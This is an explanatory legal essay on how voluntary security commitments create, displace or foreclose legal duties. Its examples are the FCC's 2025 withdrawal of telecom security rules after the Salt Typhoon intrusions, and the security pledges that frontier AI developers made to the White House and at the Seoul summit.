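# The Legal Effect of Voluntary Industry Security Commitments, from Telecom to Frontier AI

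## What a voluntary security commitment is and how it can affect a legal duty

A voluntary security commitment is a public promise, by one company or a whole industry, to follow certain security practices when no law requires the promise. Software makers, telephone carriers and the developers of the most capable AI models have all made such promises to governments in recent years. The documents usually include the word "voluntary", and some include a statement that they are not legally binding. Lawyers disagree about how much effect that statement has. A promise that no court would enforce on its own terms may still affect a lawsuit or lead a regulator to leave an industry alone.

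Suppose a cloud storage company posts "We patch critical flaws within 14 days" on its website. Patching means installing a software maker's fix for a security hole, and a flaw is critical when an attacker could do serious damage through it. The promise is hard to keep. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already using, and the median time to fully fix those flaws was 43 days, according to CyberScoop, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Now suppose the company misses its deadline, and on day 30 attackers break in through an unpatched server and destroy customers' files.

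### Three effects on a legal duty

The promise may *create* a duty. Even if no law previously set the company a patching deadline, a customer may be able to sue if the company misses the deadline it promised, or a consumer protection agency may bring a case.

A voluntary commitment may *displace* a legal duty. If the company and its competitors make their promise, a regulator may shelve a draft rule that would require patches within ten days, or never write one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, did something similar in 2025, when it withdrew a ruling on carriers' security duties and cited the carriers' commitments.

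The promise may also help to *foreclose* a duty, when a statute or court stops another authority from acting. A legislature might bar lawsuits against a company that keeps to an approved patching schedule. A court might hold that a federal scheme built around the industry's promises prevents a state from setting a stricter deadline.

Displacement and foreclosure can look the same to the customer with the lost files, who has no rule to invoke in either case. But displacement is easier to reverse. A regulator that shelved its draft rule can take it up again after a bad breach, while a regulator barred by statute must wait for the legislature to change the law.

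One document can have more than one legal effect, as the history of website privacy policies shows. The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2014) traced that history in the *Columbia Law Review*. In 1998 about 2% of websites had any privacy notice; by 2001 virtually all the most popular commercial sites did. Companies posted the notices partly to convince policymakers that self-regulation could work, and to a significant extent they succeeded. Congress passed a few statutes for particular industries and left much data collection unregulated. Then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began to bring cases against companies that broke their own policies. The notices that had helped to prevent a general privacy statute thus also gave the FTC promises to enforce. In the early years, the FTC seemed to have no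 case against a company that had promised nothing, unless some other statute covered it, so a company could lower its legal risk by making no promises.

### The forms a commitment takes

When the 14-day promise appears on the cloud company's website, it is a company policy, which the company wrote and can change on its own. AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how the developers will assess and limit severe risks from their models, are also company policies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) groups Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with pledges to governments as voluntary commitments. For legal purposes, it helps to distinguish company policies from pledges to governments because they have different authors and audiences.

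An industry code is a commitment that a trade association drafts and its members adopt. Sometimes an outside body certifies compliance. In the late 1990s, the organization TRUSTe issued privacy seals to websites that met certain basic norms. The seals were meant to reassure shoppers, but Solove and Hartzog observe that the FTC also mentioned them in its complaints against companies that had displayed them.

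Companies make some voluntary security commitments to a government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, including two about the security of their systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invites software manufacturers to sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*. On September 29, 2026, executives of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Companies sometimes get something in return for such a pledge. MLex, a regulatory news service, has reported on how the FCC can enforce "voluntary" commitments that companies made to win approval of their mergers. Those commitments are voluntary in little more than the sense that the companies chose to make them rather than lose the deal.

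A government may also write a standard and leave firms free to adopt it. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the British certification scheme Cyber Essentials. According to *Important Update* (2026) from IASME, which runs the British certification, a firm whose assessment began after April 26, 2026 fails automatically if it does not install high-risk or critical updates within 14 days of their release. About 50,000 organizations certify each year, and the change could put firms' public sector contracts at risk, according to TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk*.

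Standards of this kind can acquire legal force in stages. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive on how quickly federal civilian agencies must fix security flaws, with a three-day deadline for the most dangerous ones. The directive is only advice for everyone else, though Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director as "strongly" encouraging others to follow it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), expected agencies to write the requirements into their suppliers' contracts. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, announced that it would make matching rules mandatory from December 7, 2026, and would revoke the certification of any service still not following them after March 7, 2027. Cloud companies that want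 government business will therefore have to follow a timetable that is only advice for other cloud companies.

The simplest form is a contract. If the 14-day commitment appears in a service agreement between the company and its customer, the customer can sue for breach and need only prove the missed deadline and the resulting loss.

### The features that matter in law

A promise to install security fixes "within 14 days" sets a deadline that a company can miss, while "we take security seriously" does not, and that difference matters in court. In 2004 passengers sued Northwest Airlines for sharing their records with the federal government, contrary to its privacy policy. The court dismissed the contract claim, reasoning that "broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims" (quoted in Solove and Hartzog). Even a promise with a deadline can be ambiguous. The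 14 days might run from the release of the fix or from the day the company learns of the flaw, and the promise does not specify which machines it covers. IASME's assessment question counts from release. Coverage was harder to check. Auditors found that a small number of firms had passed after updating only the devices in the test sample, so assessors now draw a fresh sample for the retest.

The legal effect of a promise also depends on whom the company made it to. A customer who wants to enforce a company's pledge to the White House must explain why a promise to someone else gives her a claim, while a public agency has less to explain. In January 2024 the FTC warned companies selling access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. That wording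 is broad about where a promise is made, but it is less clear that a pledge to a president counts as a commitment to customers.

Many private claims fail because the plaintiff did not rely on the company's promise. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise without a contract if the company should have expected people to act on it, someone did act on it, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A hospital that chose the cloud company over a rival because of the 14-day promise, and has emails to prove it, fits that description, but a subscriber who never saw the web page does not. The Northwest passengers had not even alleged that they read the policy. The FTC does not have to identify a customer who relied on a statement, but it must show that the statement was material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision. Solove and Hartzog point out that this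 is also difficult when consumers have not read the statement.

There are two kinds of disclaimer, and CISA's pledge for software manufacturers contains both. The first is a statement that the pledge is "voluntary and not legally binding". The second limits the signatories' commitment to "a good-faith effort to work towards the goals" over the following year. The good-faith wording probably protects a company more because it narrows the promise itself, so a manufacturer that tried and failed has not broken it. The cloud company, by contrast, promised the result.

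### The sources of law

A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature, and an American agency has only the powers that statutes give it. An agency can make *rules*, which bind companies much as statutes do, if a statute allows it. It ordinarily publishes a proposal and considers public comments before adopting a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC must also publish an advance notice and give interested persons the opportunity for an informal hearing before it declares a practice unfair or deceptive by rule. Voluntary promises are attractive partly because companies can make them much more quickly.

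Agencies also publish *interpretations*, such as policy statements and guidance, which explain what they think existing law requires. These generally add no new obligations, but companies read them closely because the agency that issues them also decides whom to pursue. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from a Washington think tank to the FTC, cited a 2019 executive order requiring agencies to treat guidance as "non-binding both in law and in practice". The words "in practice" address the concern that companies may feel compelled to follow guidance even when it has no legal force. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, it took the form of guidance but advanced a theory that could override state AI laws.

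*Negligence* law comes mainly from judges. A person who has suffered harm can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in negligence cases, because courts judge a defendant against reasonable practice, not merely common practice, and documents like NIST's framework can help show what is reasonable. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) also says that courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards, though its publisher runs self-regulation programs and so has a stake in the importance of such standards. Companies see a risk in this. Wiley Rein cautioned that readers might mistake CISA's deadlines, which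 it thought close to unrealistic, for a schedule that every organization should follow.

*Consumer protection* law rests on statutes, above all section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Most discussion of broken promises concerns deception, but a company that promised nothing can still commit an unfair practice. The remedies the FTC says it can seek include injunctions, restitution and, in some instances, civil penalties. Under one provision published on GovInfo, it can sue a company that breaks an FTC rule on such practices or repeats conduct covered by a final order against it. A company therefore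 tends to face less liability for a first broken promise, if no rule covers it, than for a second one under an order. State attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer protection statutes.

Finally, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Sykes and Vanatko (2019), in *Federal Preemption*, identify that clause as the foundation of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress may write preemption into a statute expressly. Courts may also infer it, as Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) explains, for instance where Congress meant to occupy a whole field or where a company could not obey both laws at once. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law. The cloud company's promise is not a federal law, so it cannot by itself cancel a state's ten-day patching rule.

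### What "not legally binding" settles

If the cloud company had added "This statement is voluntary and not legally binding" to its web page, a court would not normally enforce its promise as a contract, because the company had plainly refused to take on a legal obligation. A regulator could not treat the promise as a rule either, because no agency had adopted it through the procedure for making rules.

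The other claims against the company do not depend on the promise being binding. The duty not to mislead consumers comes from a statute and the duty of reasonable care comes from court decisions, so the company could owe both before it promised anything. The promise is evidence of what the company told people or what it thought it could manage. A car dealer who writes "no warranty" under a false mileage figure may avoid a warranty claim but can still face a claim for misstating the mileage. Within days of the announcement of the 2023 White House pledges, the law firm Kelley Drye applied this reasoning in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* and concluded that the FTC could enforce them. This was the firm's prediction and was not based on a court ruling on the pledges.

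Privacy policies give the prediction some support. Nearly all contract claims based on them have failed, but the FTC brought just over 170 privacy-related complaints between 1997 and early 2014, by Solove and Hartzog's count. Whether privacy policies are contracts remains unsettled, and Hartzog and Solove's *Privacy as Contract?* (2026) places privacy notices somewhere between a description of policy and a binding agreement.

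*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contends that no institution can compel a leading AI developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. This is a fair description of the pledges, since a power to penalize a broken promise is not a power to stop a release, but it is too broad as a description of the law. According to BBB National Programs, the US government took export control action over Anthropic's latest models on June 12, 2026, two months after the paper appeared. Export control law does not depend on a company's promise.

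The disclaimer has still less bearing on displacement and foreclosure. A regulator can shelve a draft rule in return for a promise that nobody can enforce, leaving the cloud company's customers with neither a rule nor a contract to rely on. Foreclosure depends on the wording of the law that grants the protection. If a legislature protects companies that follow a voluntary standard, a company that follows it is protected even though it was free to ignore the standard.

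## Telecom carriers' commitments in place of security rules

In November 2025, the FCC withdrew its ruling on carriers' security duties, along with a set of proposed rules, partly because carriers had made voluntary security commitments. This is the clearest recent American example of promises replacing a legal duty. The FCC also decided that its earlier ruling had misread a statute, an argument it could have made without the carriers' promises.

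### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

In September 2024, the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone networks. It got into at least eight US communications companies, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the order that later withdrew the ruling. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* puts the number at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers took records of whom people called, when, for how long and from where, and in some cases captured audio and text messages. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. Officials have since said the campaign compromised providers in more than 80 countries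 and collected over a million American call records, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Warn Lagging IT And Communications Technology Threatens U.S. Security* (2026).

The FCC wrote that the attackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Biden administration officials said that up-to-date patching, secure configurations and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for administrators would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier", The Record reported. A rule requiring basic precautions would therefore have addressed the weaknesses that let the attackers in.

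The Salt Typhoon hackers also got into the carriers' wiretapping systems. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept calls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wrote that Salt Typhoon succeeded by exploiting the system that carriers had built for this purpose. That helps explain why the FCC looked for a security duty in CALEA.

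### The January 2025 ruling and the proposed rules

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted a declaratory ruling, a formal interpretation of existing law, on section 105 of CALEA. Under that section, a carrier must ensure that anyone who intercepts communications or accesses call-identifying information inside its "switching premises" does so only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and only with the involvement of one of the carrier's own employees. Switching premises house the equipment for routing calls. Call-identifying information is the dialing and signaling data that shows where a call came from and where it went.

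Section 105 could be read as covering only wiretaps that carriers carry out for the police, but the FCC reasoned that a carrier required to allow only authorized interception on its premises must also prevent interception by everyone else, including foreign hackers. On this reading, the duty covered how a carrier managed its network as well as the equipment it bought. The reading had some precedent in the FCC's 2019 finding that section 105 obliged carriers to guard against suppliers who might secretly activate surveillance through untrusted equipment.

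The FCC then wrote that carriers would be "unlikely" to meet their duty unless they gave employees only the access their roles required, changed default passwords, set a minimum password strength and adopted multifactor authentication. Failing to patch known vulnerabilities "would appear to fall short" as well. The agency wanted these practices across the whole enterprise because an attacker who enters through an office computer or a vendor's account can move from there to a switch. Words like "unlikely" left carriers some room to argue, but the ruling took effect immediately, and the FCC had not asked for public comment first.

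The proposed rules that came with it would have applied to many more businesses, including broadcasters, cable systems, satellite companies and internet providers. Each would have had to write and carry out a plan for managing cybersecurity and supply chain risks, and take reasonable measures to protect the systems its communications service relied on. Companies would also have had to certify every year that they had created such a plan, according to The Record. Because the rules were only a proposal, they were not binding. The FCC never published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the public comment period never began.

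### The carriers' petition and their October letter

On February 18, 2025, the trade associations CTIA (wireless), NCTA (cable) and USTelecom (broadband) asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. EPIC opposed the request ten days later, and both sides kept filing letters into the summer. By then the FCC had a new chairman, Brendan Carr, who had dissented from the ruling in January.

On October 16, the associations' lawyers at Wiley Rein sent the most important letter. According to the FCC's summary, it described the industry's cooperation with the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, and listed what carriers had done to harden their networks since Salt Typhoon. They had sped up patching, updated access controls, reviewed remote access settings, shut off unnecessary outbound connections and written stricter security terms into vendor contracts. They had also improved their "threat hunting",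 the search for intruders who have already got past a network's defenses. The January ruling also mentioned patching and access controls. The FCC's summary does not mention default passwords or multifactor authentication, although "updating access controls" could include both.

There were fewer promises about the future, and the most definite were about sharing information. Leading carriers committed to establish and join the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or C2 ISAC, whose members would exchange threat intelligence in real time. Carriers had also set up a forum for the chief security officers of American and Canadian providers, and committed to open it to "like-minded countries" that autumn. An outsider could check whether they did either, but neither commitment obliges a carrier to fix a router. The associations gave only a general assurance that the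 industry would keep improving its defenses as new threats emerged.

The FCC's order makes it easy to confuse what carriers reported with what they promised. In the introduction, the agency wrote that providers "have agreed to implement" additional controls, but it later described the same controls as steps that carriers had already taken. If the October list was only a report, it could be false, but a carrier that went back to slow patching in 2026 would not have broken any promise in it, except perhaps the general assurance.

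Two qualifiers in the FCC's summary weaken the list further. Providers had taken some of the steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and "some carriers" had taken additional ones. If a carrier left a known flaw open for four months, and a subscriber sued after hackers used it to steal her call records, the carrier could answer that patching was impractical because it meant taking a switch out of service, or that the risk had looked small at the time. A court could read the first qualifier as a promise of reasonable care and judge those answers as it would in a negligence case. But that reading would help the subscriber little, since she would need much the same evidence about costs and risks as she would without the letter. She would not gain a deadline either, because "accelerated" patching means faster than before, and the FCC did not record how fast carriers had patched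 before.

The phrase "some carriers" is a bigger problem for her because it doesn't identify any particular carrier. If three carriers sped up their patching and hers did not, the statement would still be true, and a court would have little reason to hold her carrier to it. She would have a stronger case with a statement her carrier had made in its own name. The FCC noted, for instance, that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile all assert that their practices align with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or incorporate its core functions. That framework describes desirable outcomes without prescribing how to reach them, so even these statements would leave much open to dispute.

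The letter might still help her as evidence of knowledge, because after October 2025 a large carrier could hardly claim that no one in the industry had considered faster patching.

### The FCC's two grounds for rescission

The FCC rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules on November 20, 2025. Jacobs's *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* reports that the vote was 2–1 on party lines. Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty formed the majority, and Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. The majority introduced both actions with "In light of these changes", referring to the carriers' changed practices. It then gave a legal reason and a policy reason, and called the policy reason "a separate and independent ground" for rescinding the ruling.

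CALEA allows the FCC to make rules and enforce them. The majority found nothing in the statute that allows the agency to enforce section 105 directly, and thought section 108 left that to the courts. The Communications Act, by contrast, expressly lets the FCC penalize violations of the Act itself. In 2006 the agency turned CALEA's requirements on wiretapping capability into rules so that it could enforce them, which suggests it already thought it could not enforce the statute directly. On this view, the FCC could not enforce the duty it announced in January 2025 without first making rules.

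The majority next argued that section 105 covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", whereas the January ruling referred to carriers' networks and to practices across the enterprise.

The FCC majority also argued from the meaning of "interception". CALEA borrows its definition from the Wiretap Act, which several federal appeals courts have held applies only when someone captures a communication during transmission, though the FCC acknowledged in a footnote that one appeals court had doubted this. Passwords and access controls protect stored data as well as live calls, so the majority concluded that the ruling had gone beyond what section 105 covers.

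The argument about enforcement is the strongest of these, but it limits only what the FCC can do. Carriers are still bound by section 105. The argument about place is less convincing. The FCC had already explained in its January ruling that hackers can reach a well-protected switch through the rest of the network. If so, securing only the switch does not ensure much. The majority quoted that passage but replied mainly by citing the statute's wording. The argument about interception has a similar weakness, because the same strong password can protect both live calls and stored files. Section 105 also covers "access to call-identifying information", which need not involve capturing a call in progress. The majority answered that the definition of that term was too narrow to make carriers secure all the information in their enterprises. That is probably right, but it does not settle how much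 they must secure. The FCC had invited some of this criticism in January by writing as if the duty applied to every part of a carrier's network.

None of these legal arguments depends on the carriers' commitments. The words "switching premises" would mean the same thing if the carriers had done nothing after Salt Typhoon.

The policy reason depends only partly on the carriers' commitments. The majority objected that the ruling did not tell carriers which vulnerabilities to fix first, and that it treated all carriers alike whatever their size and risk. Those objections, too, would stand without any promises. But the majority also relied directly on the associations' letter, writing that "[t]hese commitments demonstrate" that the collaborative approach was effective and the ruling unnecessary. The evidence for this was thin. The FCC cited the letter itself for the carriers' improvements, and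 gave no patching times or count of the carriers that had taken each step.

The commitments probably mattered most in the decision to withdraw the proposed rules. The legal reason alone cannot justify the withdrawal, because the majority wrote that "the proper way" to implement CALEA was through rules, with public notice and comment. The proposal began that process, and it also relied on statutes other than CALEA. The FCC could have dropped the ruling, narrowed the proposal and sought public comment. Instead it decided that one set of rules for all its licensees was the wrong approach, and that collaboration and targeted measures had together proved more successful. It had relied on industry promises before, in the wireless carriers' framework for disasters.

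It is unclear whether the promises caused the withdrawal. Carr had opposed the ruling nine months before the October letter, and the new majority might well have dropped the proposal anyway. But the letter let the majority present the decision as a change of method rather than a retreat. Whether a court would accept that explanation depends on the test judges apply when an agency changes course.

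### The case for collaboration

The majority's best argument is that carriers and agencies could act more quickly without a rulemaking. Some carriers shared signs of the intrusion with federal investigators, who helped other carriers find and remove the hackers. The industry changed a range of practices within about a year. A rulemaking would have taken time, and hackers can change their methods during the comment period. Jacobs reports that the majority feared that compliance programs would fall behind new attack techniques, and that the trade associations thought such requirements would pull security staff into paperwork.

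Carriers also vary widely in the attackers they face and the staff they have, from rural telephone companies to national wireless carriers. The FCC worried that a uniform standard would make some carriers pay for protections irrelevant to the threats they faced, while others already had adequate ones. This argument is stronger against the proposed rules, which covered many kinds of business, than against the ruling's list of basic practices, because probably every carrier should take steps such as changing default passwords.

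The argument about candor is more serious. A carrier that finds hackers in its network can help other carriers by reporting them quickly, but if the agency that receives the report can also penalize the carrier for the intrusion, the carrier's lawyers may want to review the report first. Carr said he was told during the FCC's vote on the January ruling that such action would be counterproductive and would "deter the productive collaboration" that the moment required. He did not say who told him. In USTelecom's *Effective Cybersecurity Requires “a Whole-of-Society” Approach*, Robert Mayer asks Congress for a long-term renewal of the federal information-sharing framework so that companies can report threats quickly and safely. His request also suggests a way to keep carriers candid without giving up security rules, because Congress can protect what a company reports about an attack and still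 require the company to patch its equipment.

The associations added that no private company can defend itself alone against a foreign state with "unlimited resources". That is a good reason for the government to help, but a weaker explanation for Salt Typhoon, because the hackers got in through flaws the carriers could have fixed.

### The objections

Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, supported collaboration as one part of a strategy but said it could not replace an obligation. If voluntary cooperation were enough, she wrote, Salt Typhoon would not have happened. She also warned that when the next breach came, there would be "no standards to measure compliance". A regulator investigating a breach in 2027 would have the October list, with its qualifiers, but no standard for how fast any particular carrier should have patched. Trusty had promised that the FCC would hold carriers accountable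 through monitoring, enforcement and, where appropriate, future rules. But an agency can enforce only legal duties, and the carriers' new practices were voluntary.

Gomez also disagreed with the majority about the statute. She thought section 105 placed "an affirmative cybersecurity obligation" on carriers and that the Communications Act gave the FCC authority to implement it. She feared that calling the ruling unlawful would leave the agency with fewer powers when the next attack came. She said the FCC could have fixed both the alleged vagueness and the lack of public comment with a proper rulemaking. She had proposed a bipartisan one, but her colleagues declined.

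Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected on the day of the vote. In his office's statement, *Warner Responds to FCC Rollback of Salt Typhoon Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), he said that existing voluntary measures alone "have not been sufficient" and that collaboration must come with clear, enforceable expectations. He cited two of the basic failures that Salt Typhoon had exposed: reused login credentials and the lack of multifactor authentication on highly privileged accounts. The January ruling had specifically asked for multifactor authentication.

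In a July 2025 memorandum, EPIC defended the ruling by citing the FCC's rulemaking powers under CALEA and several provisions of the Communications Act that might also support security requirements. The majority replied that rulemaking powers could not support a ruling the agency had issued without making any rules, and that the Communications Act was a separate statute. That reply defeats EPIC's defense of the ruling, but it leaves the FCC free to use the same powers to make new rules. The *Secure American Communications Act*, a bill summary from Sen. Wyden's office, attributes the intrusions to the government's failure to fully implement security requirements that Congress enacted in 1994. The bill would require the FCC to write the missing rules, so the agency could no longer choose to accept promises instead.

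### The duties that remain

The FCC pointed out that many carriers still had legal duties connected with security:

- Public companies must describe to investors how they manage cybersecurity risks, and must disclose material incidents, under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- Many carriers must take reasonable steps to protect customers' data under state laws, including those of California, New York, Texas and Virginia. In January 2025 Washington State sued T-Mobile under its consumer protection statute, alleging inadequate management of cybersecurity risks.
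- Companies that operate undersea cables must create and carry out cybersecurity plans under a rule that the FCC adopted in August 2025.
- Carriers will probably have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA under a 2022 statute, once CISA finishes the rule.

The FCC expected the incident-reporting rule in May 2026, but the date slipped to the fall, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. The statute gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA's draft has no exemption for small communications companies.

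Section 105 of CALEA belongs on the list as well, with the older FCC rules that implement it. Those rules require carriers to supervise the employees who handle wiretaps, prevent unauthorized interception, keep accurate records and submit their policies to the FCC. (Section 107 protects carriers that follow industry standards, but only for the separate duty to make lawful wiretaps possible.)

Most of these duties concern disclosure or apply to only one part of the business. The state data laws come closest to a general duty to secure a network, but they protect customers' data, and a hacker can do harm in a phone network without taking any. Gomez concluded from the majority's list that the FCC already accepted that requirements are sometimes necessary, and that the listed requirements had not addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited. The undersea cable rule supports her first point,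 because the FCC had required written security plans from cable operators three months before it chose collaboration for carriers. The majority saw no inconsistency, because the FCC had clear legal authority over cables and had taken public comments before adopting the rule.

### The GAO decision

In January 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress and advises it, whether the rescission was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That statute requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule, which loses all force if a resolution of disapproval becomes law. The FCC had not submitted the rescission.

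The FCC argued that it had decided a case rather than made a rule. Agencies can issue declaratory rulings to settle a controversy or remove uncertainty, and courts have treated these rulings as adjudication. The FCC said the rescission neither adopted nor removed any rules and only restored the status quo.

In *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (July 29, 2026), GAO rejected that argument and concluded that the rescission was a rule. GAO looked at what the FCC had done rather than what the agency had called it. An adjudication applies existing law to particular facts and parties, but the rescission applied to every carrier subject to CALEA, concerned the future, and set out a new interpretation of the statute. GAO relied on *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2012), in which a federal appeals court found that an FCC declaratory ruling had "all the hallmarks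 of products of rulemaking".

GAO relied partly on the FCC's own order in concluding that Congress could review the rescission. The majority had criticized the January ruling for imposing general requirements that belonged in a rulemaking, and GAO reasoned that cancelling such requirements was rulemaking too. The majority had also announced that it would now handle cybersecurity through targeted measures and collaboration with carriers, and had cited the carriers' promises in support of collaboration. GAO took this announcement as further confirmation that the agency had changed its policy.

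GAO's decision left the rescission in effect. GAO concluded that the FCC had to submit the order to Congress, but a resolution of disapproval would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Disapproval would presumably bring back the January ruling, but an FCC that considers the ruling unlawful would be unlikely to enforce it. GAO's reasoning also seems to apply to the January ruling, which GAO described as functioning as a rule. If the FCC never reported that ruling to Congress either, it may have the same defect. GAO did not address this question because Cantwell had not asked it.

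### The Warner-Cruz bill

On September 24, 2026, Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would keep telecom security voluntary but give it more structure. The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) would set up a working group within the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Its members would include carriers, suppliers, software companies, independent experts and seven federal bodies, among them CISA, the National Security Agency and the FCC. A Commerce Department official would co-chair the group with someone the industry members elect.

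The group would write "Industry Best Practices", which the bill defines as voluntary. It would have 18 months to write them and would review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would also create a network of independent assessors who could certify that a carrier had adopted and maintained the practices, but no carrier would have to seek certification. Members could not vote on matters from which their employers would "directly and materially benefit". This rule may be difficult to apply because the group writes standards for its own members, and a lenient standard benefits every carrier a little.

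The bill was a step back for Warner from the "enforceable expectations" he had called for ten months earlier, though he described it only as "a good start". Cruz preferred voluntary practices to "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". The bill would nevertheless fix some faults in the October letter. Carriers would have a common written standard, and outsiders would check whether a carrier met it. Certification would also identify particular companies, where the letter referred to "some carriers". If a certified company later let its multifactor authentication lapse, a regulator or customer could compare its conduct with a specific standard.

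That comparison's usefulness in court would depend on whether the bill limits legal claims. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, argues that the bill would limit both the liability of major technology firms and states' power to enforce the law against them. If Butler is right, the bill would weaken existing duties as well as leave a federal rule unwritten. Those duties could include the ones under state data security laws, which the FCC listed in 2025 as a reason carriers did not need its ruling.

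The bill was still a proposal when Butler wrote on November 13, 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

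## What frontier AI developers have promised, and three views of its legal effect

The telecom associations wrote to the FCC on behalf of a whole industry and did not identify which carriers had done what. The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly made pledges under their own names. Between July 2023 and December 2026 they made four sets of public commitments and agreed to a fifth arrangement that the US government has not published. In June 2026 President Trump also ordered officials to design a voluntary system for examining new models before release. Some of these documents contain promises precise enough to break, while others contain hardly any promises.

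### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, archived by AGORA, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first seven signatories. One of their two security commitments covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone could copy to effectively steal the model.

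In the full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". They would limit access to people whose jobs require it, set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and store the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The other security commitment was to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.

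The limit on access is the firmest of these terms because a breach can be identified without deciding what counts as reasonable security. A company that lets its sales staff download the weights, for example, has broken it. The FCC asked much the same of phone carriers in its January 2025 ruling. The insider threat term is weaker because it holds each company to the protection it gives its own most valuable trade secrets. A company that is careless with all its secrets could be equally careless with the weights and still comply.

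The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since then, but if the frontier advances as new models are released, they don't cover a model slightly weaker than a rival's best. The list of 2023 models favors the first reading, but a company defending a lawsuit would no doubt argue for the second.

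In an unusual term on duration, the companies also say they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". An intention is weaker than a promise to continue, and the clause does not specify whose regulations count. A company that wanted to end its commitment might be able to rely on a state or European statute. A new president or a new pledge does not end the commitment, because neither is a regulation. Four of the original seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed the Joint Commitment in 2026, but under the wording of the 2023 text, this did not replace their earlier promises about weights.

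Eight more companies joined in September 2023. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the clause on duration and added that managing each risk is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system". This addition makes it easier for a signatory to explain why it did less than another.

The Biden administration described the July commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) it called them a "bridge to government action". In its introduction to the July text, the administration also asserted that companies "have a duty" to make products safe and to put security first. Because the administration wrote those words, a plaintiff would struggle to use them as admissions by the companies.

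### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen organizations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The group was more international than the one at the White House and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025.

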